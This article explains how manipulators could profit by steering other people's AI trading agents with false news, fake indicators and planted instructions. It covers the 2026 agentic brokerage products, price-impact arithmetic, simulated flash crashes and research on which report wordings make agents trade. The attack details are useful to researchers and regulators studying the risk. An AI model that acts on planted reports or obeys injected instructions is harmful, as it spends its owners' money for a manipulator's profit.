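# Market manipulation through other people's AI agents

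## AI agents with wallets and brokerage accounts

An AI agent is software that uses a language model and can act without a person approving each step. Since the spring of 2026, several American brokers have let ordinary customers give such agents money to trade with, and agents that hold cryptocurrency existed before then. Market manipulation through other people's agents means getting those agents to place buy or sell orders that move a price, and profiting from the move. A manipulator can do this without the password to anyone's account, by influencing what the agents read or the prices and orders they react to.

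Suppose a speculator buys 50,000 shares of a small, rarely traded mining company at 20 cents each. She then publishes a false report that the company has won a large contract, on sites where trading agents look for news. Two hundred agents, each working for a different stranger, read the report and buy $300 of the stock apiece. Too few people are willing to sell at 20 cents to fill $60,000 of orders, so the price climbs. The speculator sells her shares during the rise at an average of 30 cents, making $5,000 before costs. Once the agents stop buying, the price falls back towards 20 cents, and the agents' owners hold shares worth less than they paid.

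This is a pump-and-dump, an old fraud in which someone buys an asset, causes others to bid up its price and then sells to them. Having software do the bidding is new. Steering means causing someone else's agent to trade as an outsider wants, and an induced order is the real order that the agent then places. The mining stock trades in a thin market, where there are so few standing offers to buy or sell that modest orders move the price.

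### How a language model comes to place an order

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot buy anything on its own. Developers turn it into an agent by giving it tools, which are functions it can call by writing a request in a set format, and by running it in a loop. On each pass, the model receives the owner's goal and whatever it has gathered so far, writes out some reasoning, and calls a tool. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the text for the next pass.

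An agent asked by its owner to look for undervalued mining companies might call tools to fetch prices, then search results, then a news story or a thread of strangers' posts. If the model concludes that a stock looks undervalued, it checks how much cash the account holds and calls the tool that places an order. The owner's request and the strangers' posts both reach the model as text, and the model has to work out from that text how much weight to give each.

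*Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, a research survey by Aldridge, An and colleagues (2026), describes conventional trading software as executing predetermined strategies on fixed rules, whereas an agent adapts its strategy as the market changes, in pursuit of objectives that people have set. Some of the research designs it reviews use outside text as a standing input to trading decisions. In one, a sub-agent handles facts such as blockchain data and factual news, another handles investor opinion and social sentiment, and a third combines their output into a trade. A further agent reviews the results and adjusts how much weight each stream gets next time. Another design, FINMEM, stores daily news in a shallow layer of memory and quarterly reports in a deeper one, so something the agent read last week can still affect what it buys today.

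A program that buys whenever a share drops 2% responds only to the price, so a manipulator can influence it only by trading. If an agent searches for news, a manipulator may be able to influence it just by publishing something.

### Access through a wallet

A blockchain is a shared ledger, kept by many computers, of who holds which tokens. Each ordinary account on it has a private key, a secret number that lets anyone who has it sign transactions from that account. The network will carry out a valid transaction regardless of who signed it or why. A wallet is the key together with the software that uses it.

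To give an agent a wallet, the owner creates a new key, sends some tokens to the matching address and lets the agent's software use the key. Some owners keep the key on the machine that runs the agent, while others leave it with a wallet service, which signs transactions at the agent's request and may enforce spending limits. When the model chooses a trade, it calls a tool that drafts the transaction, such as a swap of one token for another. The wallet signs the draft and the software broadcasts it to the network, which usually makes it final within seconds or minutes.

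There is no broker to refuse or reverse the trade. Unless the owner or the wallet service has set limits, the key that signs a swap can also sign a transfer of everything in the wallet to a stranger.

### Access through a broker

Retail customers could automate their trading long before 2026. Interactive Brokers, for example, has for years let customers' own programs place orders through an interface, but someone had to write those programs. The newer products rely on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to outside services. A broker that runs an MCP server publishes a list of tools that any compatible AI application can call.

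Robinhood, a retail broker with more than 28 million customers, explains in its *Agentic Trading overview* how customers can connect an AI agent. The customer picks an AI application, such as Claude, ChatGPT or Grok, and adds the address of Robinhood's server to its settings. The customer then logs in to Robinhood, authorises the connection, and opens a separate "agentic" account, which has to be opened on a desktop computer. The customer moves money into that account and tells the agent in plain English what to do. The agent can read the balances, positions, order history and account numbers of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, but it can trade only in the agentic account.

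Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* described in June tools that let an agent search for a company's ticker, fetch live quotes for up to 20 stocks at once, check whether a stock was tradable, simulate an order to see any warnings, place the order and cancel it. The agent could place only "long" orders, so it could buy shares and sell shares it held, but could not bet on a fall by selling borrowed ones. An outsider who steers such an agent can therefore make it buy shares until the account's cash runs out, but can make it sell only shares it already holds. These limits make the agent more useful for a pump-and-dump than for a scheme to push a price down.

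### The retail products of 2026

Most of these products arrived within about four months. According to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026), the broker Public began rolling out a feature called Agents on 31 March. Robinhood followed on 27 May, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced Coinbase for Agents on 11 June. SoFi, a financial services company, launched Composer in late June, just after buying Composer Securities. Kraken, another cryptocurrency exchange, has said it will build the next version of its app around agents. Webull, another broker, also has a product. By November, Finder rated its range of assets as wider than Robinhood's because Webull customers could let an agent trade futures and event contracts.

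The products differ in how much they leave to the model. Robinhood and Webull let customers connect an outside agent. SoFi's Composer executes strategies that the customer has already reviewed, and Finder recommends it to cautious investors for that reason. A false news story is less likely to change a trade when the rules were set in advance, but a strategy that reacts to prices will still react to a manipulated price. Sources disagree about Public. Finder says Public's AI works only within Public's own app, while *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) lists Public with eToro and Coinbase among the firms whose users can connect their own agents through MCP.

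Robinhood has published the most detail. At launch, Robinhood (2026) promised that an agent could access only the money in its dedicated account, and that the customer would get a push notification for every trade, could watch a live feed of activity, and could disconnect the agent with one tap. Agents would also preview orders "when appropriate". The beta version covered only shares. Abhishek Fatehpuria, a Robinhood vice president, told Fortune (2026) that the company wanted early adopters to bring their own tools and planned to learn from them.

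Robinhood let agents trade options soon afterwards and cryptocurrency in July. Finder reports that, as of November, agents could not place options orders that combine several contracts, and could not transfer, stake or lend cryptocurrency. Because of the bar on transfers, a Robinhood agent misled by a planted message cannot send its owner's tokens to the person who planted it, but it can still spend the balance on a token that person is selling.

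On 29 September Robinhood (2026) announced Robinhood Agents, a version inside its own app that needs no outside software. Roberts reported that the rollout to all customers was starting that week, but the company said only that it was "coming soon". By late October the chief executive, Vlad Tenev, was telling investors that customers could trade with agents directly in the app. In the demonstration Roberts watched, the user chose among two OpenAI models and one from Anthropic, and could cap how much the agent traded at a time.

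Approval of each trade is the strongest of these controls, but its coverage is uneven. Robinhood turns approval on by default for its in-app agents, and customers can turn it off. A customer can tell an outside agent to ask first, but the broker doesn't enforce that instruction. Finder found in November that Robinhood was still rolling out its own approval step to accounts used by outside agents. Robinhood warns that an agent can trade without confirmation if its owner has told it to act without asking. Even when approval is on, it protects owners only if they would notice what the agent missed. An owner who looks up the mining company after the agent proposes it may well find the same false report.

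Robinhood is also preparing a feature called "Loops", which would let an agent repeat a strategy around the clock. Owners would find it harder to keep approval turned on, since the agent could trade while they sleep. At the end of October, Robinhood still listed the feature as coming soon. The company already offers overnight trading in hundreds of stocks and funds on weekdays and plans to add weekends. Overnight sessions generally have fewer buyers and sellers than the regular trading day, so a modest order placed then tends to move the price further.

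Robinhood's suggested uses show what these agents are likely to read. In its sample requests, an agent goes through news and industry reports to build a portfolio of "little-known tickers across the AI supply chain", or weighs news and social sentiment before making the case for and against a stock. One of the paid data services Robinhood announced in September costs $8 a month and tracks emerging narratives in social chatter across thousands of American stocks. These are sensible things for an investor to want, but they also point agents towards thinly traded companies and material that anyone can write.

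### How much money the agents hold

Use has grown quickly. By early July, Robinhood's customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts. Fatehpuria told The Information that people were mostly experimenting: some set an agent against their own stock-picking, some set agents against each other, and some seemed to want research more than trades. On 29 July, Robinhood (2026) reported that nearly 100,000 customers had such accounts and held over $100 million in them, or about $1,000 per customer. Customer numbers passed 150,000 by late September. Tenev put the assets at more than $250 million in the October earnings call, according to a translation on the Chinese financial site 金融界 (*Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会*, 2026). Finder has since reported about 200,000 customers and more than $1.6 billion of trades, citing Robinhood.

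Robinhood announced that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day, and those tools include checking a quote or a balance. Roberts wrote that agents were "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day, which is misleading. With 150,000 accounts, that is about 200 tool calls per account per day, most of them presumably look-ups. The figure does show how often some of these agents check the market.

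$250 million is only about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion that customers keep at Robinhood. But a manipulator would compare it with the amount of trading in the asset she has bought. Just one percent of it, $2.5 million, would go unnoticed in the shares of a very large company but could overwhelm the sellers in a stock that trades a few tens of thousands of dollars a day.

It is harder to judge whether many agents would ever buy the same small stock at once. Customers give their agents different goals, and many do not let them trade freely. But many accounts may run the same few models on the same data, particularly as Robinhood is offering one OpenAI model free until the end of the year. If one copy of a model acts on a report, there is a fair chance that another copy will too. Roberts discusses a hypothetical case in which agents move into or out of an asset together, perhaps with malicious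 actors involved.

### Order books, pools and liquidity

Most stock exchanges use an order book, a list of the prices at which people have offered to buy or sell and the amounts they want to trade. The highest offer to buy is the bid, the lowest offer to sell is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread. Someone who wants to buy immediately gets the cheapest shares on offer first, then pays higher prices for the rest if there aren't enough at that price.

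Suppose the book for the mining company has 10,000 shares for sale at 20 cents, another 10,000 at 21 cents and 10,000 more at 24 cents. If agents together buy 25,000 shares at once, they take all of the first two lots and half of the third. They pay $5,300, an average of about 21 cents a share, and the latest price everyone sees is now 24 cents, a fifth higher than before. The price change that an order causes is its price impact. A market has liquidity when traders can buy or sell a sizeable amount quickly with little price impact, and a thin market lacks it.

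Many tokens trade without an order book. An automated market maker is a program on a blockchain that holds a pool of two assets, for example a new token and a digital dollar, and trades with anyone at a price set by a formula. Each purchase takes tokens out of the pool and adds dollars, which raises the price for the next buyer. A purchase of a given size raises the price more in a smaller pool. Anyone can create a token and open a pool for it in minutes, so there are always plenty of tokens with very thin markets. Automated market makers are one type of exchange that runs on a blockchain with no company matching the orders. Robinhood opened its own blockchain on 1 July, and Tenev said in the call carried by 金融界 that such exchanges had handled more than $100 billion of trading on it by late October.

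Manipulators have three main ways to mislead a market. They can spread false information, as in the mining example. They can place deceptive orders, as a spoofer does by entering large buy orders and planning to cancel them, so that others see demand that does not exist. Or they can make real trades to move a price, for instance by buying heavily in the last minute of the day to raise the closing price, or by trading back and forth between accounts they control to make a rarely traded stock look active.

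All of these predate computers, and each depends on somebody reacting. An agent can be the one that reacts in every case, but what it can see depends on its tools. The tools Robinhood listed in June returned quotes but had no function for viewing the full order book, so a spoofer's orders would have affected an agent using only those tools if, and only if, they changed the quoted price. A false news story would reach any agent able to search the web.

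### Theft, steering and manipulation with one's own AI

Stealing from an agent differs from steering it, though both can start the same way. A thief obtains the private key to an agent's wallet, or plants a message that causes the agent to send its tokens to the thief's address. The thief gains what the owner loses, and the depth of the market for those tokens matters only when the thief wants to sell them.

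An owner whose agent has been steered may find nothing missing. The account shows a purchase made by the owner's authorised agent at the market price, perhaps with a tidy explanation, but the owner now holds an overpriced stock instead of dollars. The manipulator's profit depends on the price having moved, and it appears in another account, which may have no visible link to the first. The manipulator also has to share the gains with anyone else who sold while the agents were buying. In the mining example, the agents spent $60,000 and the speculator received $15,000, so other sellers took most of the money.

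The same technique for planting a hidden message could make an agent send tokens away or buy a particular token, and security researchers may report both as successful attacks. Only the purchase is relevant to market manipulation, and only if it is large enough, alone or with others like it, to affect the price.

Someone can also manipulate a market with their own AI, perhaps by having it write hundreds of fake posts about a stock or decide when to enter and cancel spoof orders. The victims can all be human. Much of the public worry about AI and market manipulation concerns this case, which raises its own legal puzzle when the software arrives at a manipulative strategy that its owner never asked for. Steering works through other people's agents, so the manipulator needs no AI of her own; the speculator in the example could have typed her false report by hand. A scheme can also combine the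 two, when one person's model writes the stories that other people's agents read.

Account takeover means gaining control of another person's brokerage account or wallet without permission. It can resemble either theft or steering. An intruder who empties the account is a thief, but some intruders instead use it to buy a thinly traded stock they already own and profit from the effect on its price. Someone who steers an agent profits the same way, but without breaking into the account.

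## How steered orders move a thin market and who profits

Someone who steers a crowd of agents makes money only if the agents' orders move the price by more than her trading costs. Two simple models predict how far the price will move, one for order books and one for automated market makers.

### Price impact in an order book

The economist Albert Kyle published the standard model in 1985. In it, dealers called market makers set the price after seeing how many more shares people want to buy than to sell. They cannot see who sent the orders. Some buyers may know something good about the company, while others buy for reasons that have nothing to do with its value. Heavy buying makes it likelier that somebody knows something, so the market makers raise the price in proportion:

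price change = λ × net order flow

Net order flow is the number of shares bought minus the number sold by people who want to trade immediately. Lambda (λ) is the price change per share of net order flow. It is larger when some traders may have valuable private knowledge, and smaller when there is plenty of uninformed trading. Steered agents have no private knowledge, but a market maker who sees only their orders will raise the price as if they might have some.

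In the mining company's order book, buying 25,000 shares raised the price from 20 to 24 cents, so λ is 0.00016 cents per share. If other holders sell 10,000 shares during the same rush, net order flow is 15,000 shares and the model predicts a rise of only 2.4 cents.

If the speculator buys q shares, the agents then buy Q shares, and she sells afterward, her profit in the model is λ × q × Q. Her own purchase earns her nothing, because it raises her average buying and selling prices by the same amount. If she buys 10,000 shares and the agents buy 25,000, she makes $400 before costs. Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, proves a similar result for automated market makers: traders cannot profit from their own price impact on a round trip, but they can profit by trading ahead of a predictable crowd.

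Barone and Lillo (2026), in *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade*, summarise research finding that the price change in real markets grows roughly with the square root of an order's size, so an order four times as large moves the price about twice as far. Kyle's model, which assumes a straight-line relationship, may therefore exaggerate what a very large crowd of agents can do. Part of the price change also fades after the order ends, so the speculator has to sell before the price slips back. Most of that research, however, covers large orders that one trader spreads over time, whereas steered agents may all buy within minutes.

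### Price impact in an automated market maker

A common type of automated market maker follows the constant-product rule, x × y = k, where x is the number of tokens in the pool, y is the number of dollars, and k stays fixed while people trade. The price of a token is y divided by x. A buyer adds dollars and takes out just enough tokens to keep k the same.

Suppose a pool holds $100,000 and 1,000,000 tokens, and charges no fees. An outsider spends $10,000 on tokens, steered agents spend $40,000, and the outsider then sells everything she bought.

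| Step | Dollars in pool | Tokens in pool | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10.0 cents |
| Outsider buys for $10,000 | 110,000 | 909,091 | 12.1 cents |
| Agents buy for $40,000 | 150,000 | 666,667 | 22.5 cents |
| Outsider sells for $18,000 | 132,000 | 757,576 | 17.4 cents |
| Agents sell for $32,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10.0 cents |

The outsider buys 90,909 tokens at an average of 11 cents and sells them at an average of 19.8 cents, for a gain of $8,000. The agents buy 242,424 tokens at an average of 16.5 cents, or $40,000 in total. After the outsider has left, the price is 17.4 cents, so the agents' tokens appear to be worth $42,240. But that price applies only to the next small sale. If the agents sell everything, they push the price back to 10 cents and receive $32,000, so they lose the same $8,000 that the outsider gained.

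The outsider gets all of that gain only because nobody else sells. If someone who already owned 90,909 tokens sells them just before she does, that person receives the $18,000 and she receives $14,143, which cuts her gain roughly in half.

If the pool were a thousand times deeper, with 100 million dollars and a billion tokens, the same three trades would earn the outsider about $8. A fee of 0.3% on each trade would cost her about $60, so she would lose money.

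When the trades are small compared with the pool, the outsider gains, before fees, about twice her purchase times the agents' purchases, divided by the dollars in the pool. She pays about twice her purchase times the fee rate in fees. She therefore breaks even when the agents spend roughly the fee rate times the dollars in the pool, however much she buys. At a 0.3% fee, that is about $300 in the small pool and $300,000 in the large one.

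### How much one agent buys

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, estimated how much buying a single agent can supply. They gave an agent $10,000 of its own money and $10,000 of borrowed money, then ran it day by day through two months of past prices for six large and mid-sized companies. False good news led it to place about $16,000 of orders each time, or 80% of what it could spend. One post can reach any number of agents at no extra cost, so total buying grows with the number of agents that act on it.

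The number of agents needed also depends on how much money each one has. Robinhood's agent accounts held very roughly $1,500 each in October. If such an agent also spent 80% of its money, it would place $1,200 of orders, so about 33 agents would supply the $40,000 in the example.

Wang and Saxena estimate the resulting slippage, the difference between the price a trader expects and the price the order gets, at $5 to $20 per agent. They based this on an assumed λ of about one ten-millionth of a dollar per share, which they consider typical of a thinly traded stock, not on measured slippage. Their range fits a share priced at about a dollar. Buying 16,000 such shares would raise the price by 0.16 cents and cost the agent about $13 extra.

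From this they estimate that someone trading ahead of the agents could make about $10 per agent, and they add that the impact would grow faster than the number of agents if the orders arrived together. In Kyle's model it grows much faster. If 100 agents each bought 16,000 of these shares at once, the price would rise by 16 cents and the agents would overpay by $128,000 in total. Multiplying one agent's slippage of $13 by 100 gives only $1,300, because it leaves out what each agent pays for the price rise that the others cause.

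The attacker in this study can only publish posts, so she cannot profit from the attack. To do that, she would need capital to buy beforehand, access to a broker and the ability to trade quickly. Wang and Saxena leave open how many agents it would take to make this worthwhile. Their test could not measure this because it filled every order at a historical price, which the agent's trading could not change.

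It did show that steered agents don't necessarily lose money in deep markets. Agents that read false good news every day finished the two months an average of $1,309 ahead of unsteered ones, mostly because one of the six stocks, Micron, did well, but an outsider would have gained nothing from that.

### A simulated crash

Wang and Saxena's review *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) includes a simulation in which agents' orders move the price of a stock. They first asked three language models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, how they would trade a holding of 300 shares in various conditions. After an unsourced headline about an investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, all three usually chose to sell the entire holding. Wang and Saxena then had the simulated agents buy and sell as often as the models had.

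The simulated stock has a true value of $100 and trades for one hour. Its price follows Kyle's rule, with a λ that starts at 0.04 cents per share and can rise fivefold when the price becomes volatile. Other participants, called value traders, buy when the price drops below $100, at 80 shares a second for every dollar of the gap. Each agent decides once every four minutes, at staggered times.

Without agents, the fake headline lowered the price by 0.1%. Wang and Saxena count a fall of at least 5% as a flash crash. When agents followed the DeepSeek model's choices, flash crashes occurred in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% with 150, and 92% with 200. With 300 or more agents, every run had a flash crash, whichever of the three models the agents followed.

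The speed of the selling explains why so few agents are enough. In a run without agents, a large seller sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, and the price fell by 2.6%. Value traders buy that many shares a second once the price is $2.50 too low. Four hundred agents owned the same number of shares but sold them in about four minutes, or 500 a second, and the price fell by 9.6% on average. It recovered within minutes, so the agents' owners had sold near the bottom. Someone who borrowed shares and sold them before posting the headline could have bought them back at a lower price.

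Some agents made a price fall worse without any false news. The DeepSeek model often sold when the price was dropping and its holding had lost money. With 300 agents following its choices, the 2.6% fall caused by the large seller became a flash crash in 94% of runs. Agents following the OpenAI model's choices did not react to the price alone and left the fall unchanged.

American exchanges pause trading in a large stock if its price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a 5% band around its average over the previous five minutes. When Wang and Saxena added this rule, the headline triggered no pauses in 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents, because the selling was spread over four minutes and the average fell along with the price. The band still reduced the fall a little, to 8.2% with 400 DeepSeek agents. In a larger crash that began with heavy selling by someone else, pauses reduced the fall from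 17.3% to 12.9%. Freezing the agents' new orders after a sudden drop worked much better, limiting the fall after the headline to 1.1%.

The thresholds are higher than they sound because each simulated agent has $30,000 in the same stock, about 20 times the average balance of a Robinhood agent account. The 200 agents that usually caused a crash owned $6 million of stock, which would take about 4,000 average accounts with all their money in that one company. Wang and Saxena found that a market five times deeper always crashed with 1,500 agents, which they compare to 1% of Robinhood's 150,000 accounts. But those agents hold as much money as about a fifth of the accounts. On the other hand, the simulated stock falls only 2.6% when $12 million of it is sold, and many small stocks and tokens could not absorb a sale a hundredth that size.

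### Whether agents would trade together

This kind of manipulation depends on many agents making the same trade at nearly the same time. Many of them share a model and a news feed, and even different models may have learned similar behavior in training, such as treating a report as reliable when it names an official source.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested how alike models are. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each model's trading that the gap between price and true value could explain. If what remains has variance σ² for one agent and an average correlation of ρ between agents, then the average across N agents has variance

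ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N

Adding agents shrinks the second term, because their differences cancel out, but not the first. In this test, about half the variance of a single model would have remained however many models were combined. More capable models were more alike, but sharing a developer made no significant difference. An investor who switches to another company's model may therefore gain little independence. The evidence is thin, since the 21 pairs come from only seven models, all well behind today's best.

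Acting alike can help a market when agents have accurate information. In a simulated market run by Ross and colleagues, prices stayed closer to true value as the share of such agents rose. The researchers then gave every agent eight comments per round claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. When all the traders were AI agents, pricing errors grew to five to seven times those in a market of random traders. This was a severe test because every agent saw the comments in every round, and the comments included instructions to trade on the lower value.

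The best evidence from real trading comes from a 21-day contest in February and March 2026, recorded in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026). In the contest, 3,505 customer-funded agents, all using the same Qwen model, traded 12 joke cryptocurrencies through automated market makers. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought a token called FEET within one hour. On 3,878 occasions, ten or more agents sold within ten minutes. Fees were 2.3% per trade, so an outsider could have profited from such a rush only if the agents spent at least about 2.3% of the dollars in a pool.

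These agents had only 12 tokens to choose from, so they were more likely to choose the same one. But they often disagreed. Barton and colleagues found that 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute periods with both buying and selling. This weakens the case that the agents all traded in the same direction, though it does not show that buying and selling were equal.

In a second group of agents, which mostly traded with pretend money, what the software displayed affected what the agents bought. The software showed each agent the top three tokens in lists such as the day's biggest gainers. Agents chose the third-ranked gainer 290 times and the fourth, which the list left out, only 160 times. Agents running the same software can therefore buy the same token just because the software lists it for all of them.

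Even copies of one model do not always make the same trade. When Barton and colleagues repeated identical scenarios and required a trade, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of token or direction in 35% of cases, and two Qwen models did so in 90% to 95%. *TrustTrade* (2026) also reports that agents using GPT-4o-mini often made different decisions in identical market conditions. Neither test used dramatic false news. Agents may choose different trades when many are reasonable, but still make the same trade after a false report that a company's chief executive has just been arrested.

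Wang and Saxena tested several kinds of variety in their simulated crash. The percentages are the share of runs in which the fake headline caused a flash crash. Agents followed the DeepSeek model except in runs that mixed the three models.

| Change to the simulation | 200 agents | 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 93% | 100% |
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% |
| Five investor personalities | 4% | 100% |
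| Headline reaches half the agents | 0% | 100% |
| Each agent decides on its own schedule, every 1 to 10 minutes | 0% | 13% |

Mixing models did little to prevent a crash, because all three usually sold on the headline. Giving agents different personalities, such as a patient saver or a day trader, raised the number of agents needed to crash the market. Putting agents on different schedules helped most because it gave value traders time to buy, but 600 such agents still crashed the market in 97% of runs. Timing matters for real agents too, because one that checks the news every minute and one that checks each morning will not buy together, even if they reach the same conclusion.

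### Whether other traders absorb the orders

Other traders can limit a price rise by selling to the agents. Barone and Lillo found evidence of this on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange with a public order book. Some traders there use a built-in tool that splits a large order into small pieces and shows everyone the whole plan in advance. Other traders responded by placing more offers on the side needed to fill the order, and these visible orders moved the price about 0.09 percentage points less than comparable hidden ones.

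A likely reason is that people who announce their plans seldom have secret information, so trading with them is safer. Steered agents do not announce their orders, which arrive just after what looks like important news. A market maker who suspects that the news is false has reason to sell to them, but one who thinks it might be true has reason to raise the price or withdraw. The Hyperliquid evidence applies best once traders have recognised that the agents are buying because they were steered.

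Market makers can also leave suddenly. In Aldridge's model, they earn a small payment for trading against a crowd and lose money if the price keeps moving in the crowd's direction. Once enough money follows the trend, they all withdraw at once, and they return only after much of that money has left. Other traders join the crowd to profit when it is predictable enough, which pushes the price further.

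Rosenzweig (2026), in *Agentic Limit Order Books*, found similar limits in a simulated order book run by agents that had learned to trade by trial and error. With too few agents offering to buy and sell, one side of the book emptied in more than 90% of runs. More agents kept the market working while outside orders were balanced, but persistent buying or selling in one direction would eventually exhaust any fixed number of them. The effect of a single large order faded when the market was calm and grew when it was already volatile. However, Rosenzweig's agents were nearly identical, while real market makers differ in how much they can hold and when they withdraw.

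## Steering an agent with false news and data

An outsider can steer an agent by planting false news or data where the agent will read it and treat it as evidence. Researchers call this information injection. Fraudsters have long misled human investors in the same way, sometimes moving prices sharply.

### Hoaxes that moved prices

In August 2000, Mark Jakob sent a fake press release about Emulex, a network equipment maker, to Internet Wire, a distribution service where he had once worked. He had lost almost $100,000 betting against Emulex's shares. In the release, he claimed that the company's chief executive had resigned, that it was restating its profits, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was investigating it. Internet Wire sent out the release, and several financial news services repeated it. Emulex shares fell from about $104 to $43 in 16 minutes, before the Nasdaq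 exchange halted trading. Jakob closed his losing bet, bought shares cheaply and made about $240,000 as the price recovered.

James Craig, a Scottish trader, had less success. According to a November 2015 SEC complaint, he opened Twitter accounts in January 2013 that imitated two well-known investment research firms. He used one to tweet that Audience, a maker of audio chips, was under investigation, and its shares fell 28% before Nasdaq halted trading. The next day he used the other to attack Sarepta Therapeutics, a drug company, whose shares fell 16%. Craig moved both prices but largely failed to profit from trading the stocks. The people behind a false report about the landowner Farmland Partners prepared better: before the report appeared, they had bet that the company's shares would fall (University of Colorado Boulder, 2025).

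On 23 April 2013, the Syrian Electronic Army, a group of hackers who supported Syria's government, took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Within three minutes, the companies in the S&P 500 index lost an estimated $136 billion in value. They regained it within minutes of the report's denial.

It is unclear how much automated readers contributed to any of these falls. Few traders used software to read news in 2000, and human sellers are enough to explain Emulex's fall. Many commentators blamed the 2013 crash on programs that scanned tweets for alarming words, and its speed fits that explanation. But programs that tracked only prices could also have sold because others were selling. Wang and Saxena know of no published estimate of how many automated readers took part.

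### False reports compared with planted instructions

Wang and Saxena's *Fake News, Real Crashes* is the most detailed test of information injection on trading agents. Their agent was about 130 lines of code around GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. For each decision, the model received a stock's recent prices and technical indicators, the agent's cash and holdings, and some news. It chose in a single step whether to buy, sell or hold, and how many shares to trade. It had no tools, so it could not search for other reports.

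Wang and Saxena recorded the agent's decisions when it was given ordinary news about 15 American companies, then had it decide again with false information or hostile instructions added. They counted an attack as successful if the agent changed either its action or the number of shares. The study covered about 10,000 decisions.

| What Wang and Saxena planted | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| A false fact, such as an executive's arrest | 79% |
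| False technical indicators | 65% |
| One false conclusion credited to several sources | 62% |
| A one-sided selection of indicators | 53% |
| Vague claims that investors' mood had shifted | 51% |
| **All false information** | **62%** |
| **All planted instructions** | **14%** |

The instructions told the agent to ignore its rules, for example, or were presented as coming from someone with authority over it. Planting such instructions is called prompt injection. The agent mostly stuck to its assigned task, but that task included reacting to important news, so a false report of an arrest worked without the agent breaking any rule. The comparison is slightly unfair because one of the four kinds of instruction was meant to make the agent misuse tools it didn't have. Without that kind, instructions succeeded 16% of the time.

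Chance does not explain the changes in the agent's decisions. When Wang and Saxena repeated the ordinary decisions 150 times with nothing added, its decision never changed. In 95% of the successful attacks, the action itself changed, not just the size of the order.

A manipulator also needs the agent to trade in the right direction. In 990 further runs, Wang and Saxena tried 22 kinds of false event, each meant to make the agent either buy or sell. When the agent changed its decision, it did what they intended 87% of the time, and most of the other changes were purchases it cancelled after bad news. Vague stories about a stock's momentum worked much less well, changing only 26% of decisions, about half of them in the intended direction.

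Good news changed more decisions than bad news. A report of better-than-expected earnings changed 71% of decisions, compared with 22% for worse-than-expected earnings. Most of these agents owned nothing and had no plan to buy, so good news could prompt them to buy, while bad news often left their decisions unchanged. This suits a pump-and-dump scheme, in which the manipulator needs others to buy.

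### Wording, holdings and the choice of stock

Two short reports changed the decision on all 15 stocks in all ten repetitions. One said police had arrested the chief executive, and the other said the finance chief had resigned after admitting to inflated revenue. But when Wang and Saxena removed either the official source or the signs of urgency from the arrest report, its success rate fell from 100% to zero. Calling a report unconfirmed cut success by 60% to 80%.

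The agent seems to have judged the report by how credible it looked, since the claim was the same and the agent had no way to check it. This part of the evidence is thin because each wording was tried on a single stock with five repetitions. The result may not hold for other systems either. Wang and Saxena point out that *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) found that the claimed publisher made no difference when AI forecasters read planted articles.

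The effect of false technical indicators also depended on what the agent was about to do. They succeeded 91% of the time when it would otherwise have done nothing, but only 12% when it was about to buy. In the second case, the real indicators were already buy signals, and the false ones mostly matched them. False facts worked in both cases and always reversed a planned purchase. The first case covers ten companies and the second covers five different ones, so differences between the stocks may explain some of the gap.

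When the agent already owned shares, no attack registered as a success, but only because the agent was going to sell them anyway, so a false report meant to make it sell changed nothing. Attacks succeeded 70% of the time when the agent had an aggressive trading style and 28% when it had a cautious one. The cautious style gave complete protection only on three stocks that the agent had no plan to buy. On the two it did plan to buy, attacks still worked 70% of the time.

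Average success ranged from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon. A false report about one company rarely affected trading in another (a 7% success rate), so a manipulator has to write about the stock she wants the agent to trade. One report may be enough. Wang and Saxena surrounded a false report with up to 240 other headlines, and it succeeded every time on the three stocks they tried, but the other headlines were general market news and none contradicted the report.

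### Replays on other models

Wang and Saxena used cheap models for most of the study because news loses its trading value within seconds or minutes, and cheap models respond quickly. This is reasonable for an agent racing to trade on headlines. But many retail customers connect the AI application they already use, which may run a stronger model and be able to search the web. Such an agent could look for confirmation of a reported arrest and find none, although it might also find copies of the false report.

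In a small test of five attacks on five stocks, GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, changed its decision 44% of the time, compared with 65% for GPT-4o-mini. It ignored the false indicators and the invented agreement among sources, both of which contradicted the real indicators in its input. False facts still succeeded 93% of the time, because nothing in the input contradicted them.

GPT-5, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in August 2025, changed its decision in 45% of cases. The false arrest report did not work on the two stocks that GPT-5 would not otherwise have traded, but it worked between 33% and 100% of the time on the other three. False indicators worked on GPT-5 in 60% of cases but never on GPT-4o. The test covered few stocks and attacks, so these differences are only suggestive. Wang and Saxena did not test the newer models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released.

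Wang and Saxena's results also depended on how the false reports were presented. In most of the study, the false report came at the end of the news and was labelled as adversarial. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every report presented this way. When Wang and Saxena put the same reports at the top as ordinary headlines, Claude changed its decision 46% of the time, and three small models from OpenAI and Google did so 60% to 72% of the time. They had chosen reports that worked well on GPT-4o-mini, so a random selection would probably change fewer decisions. But they tested GPT-5 only with labelled reports, so its 45% rate could be too low.

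### Other experiments on trading programs

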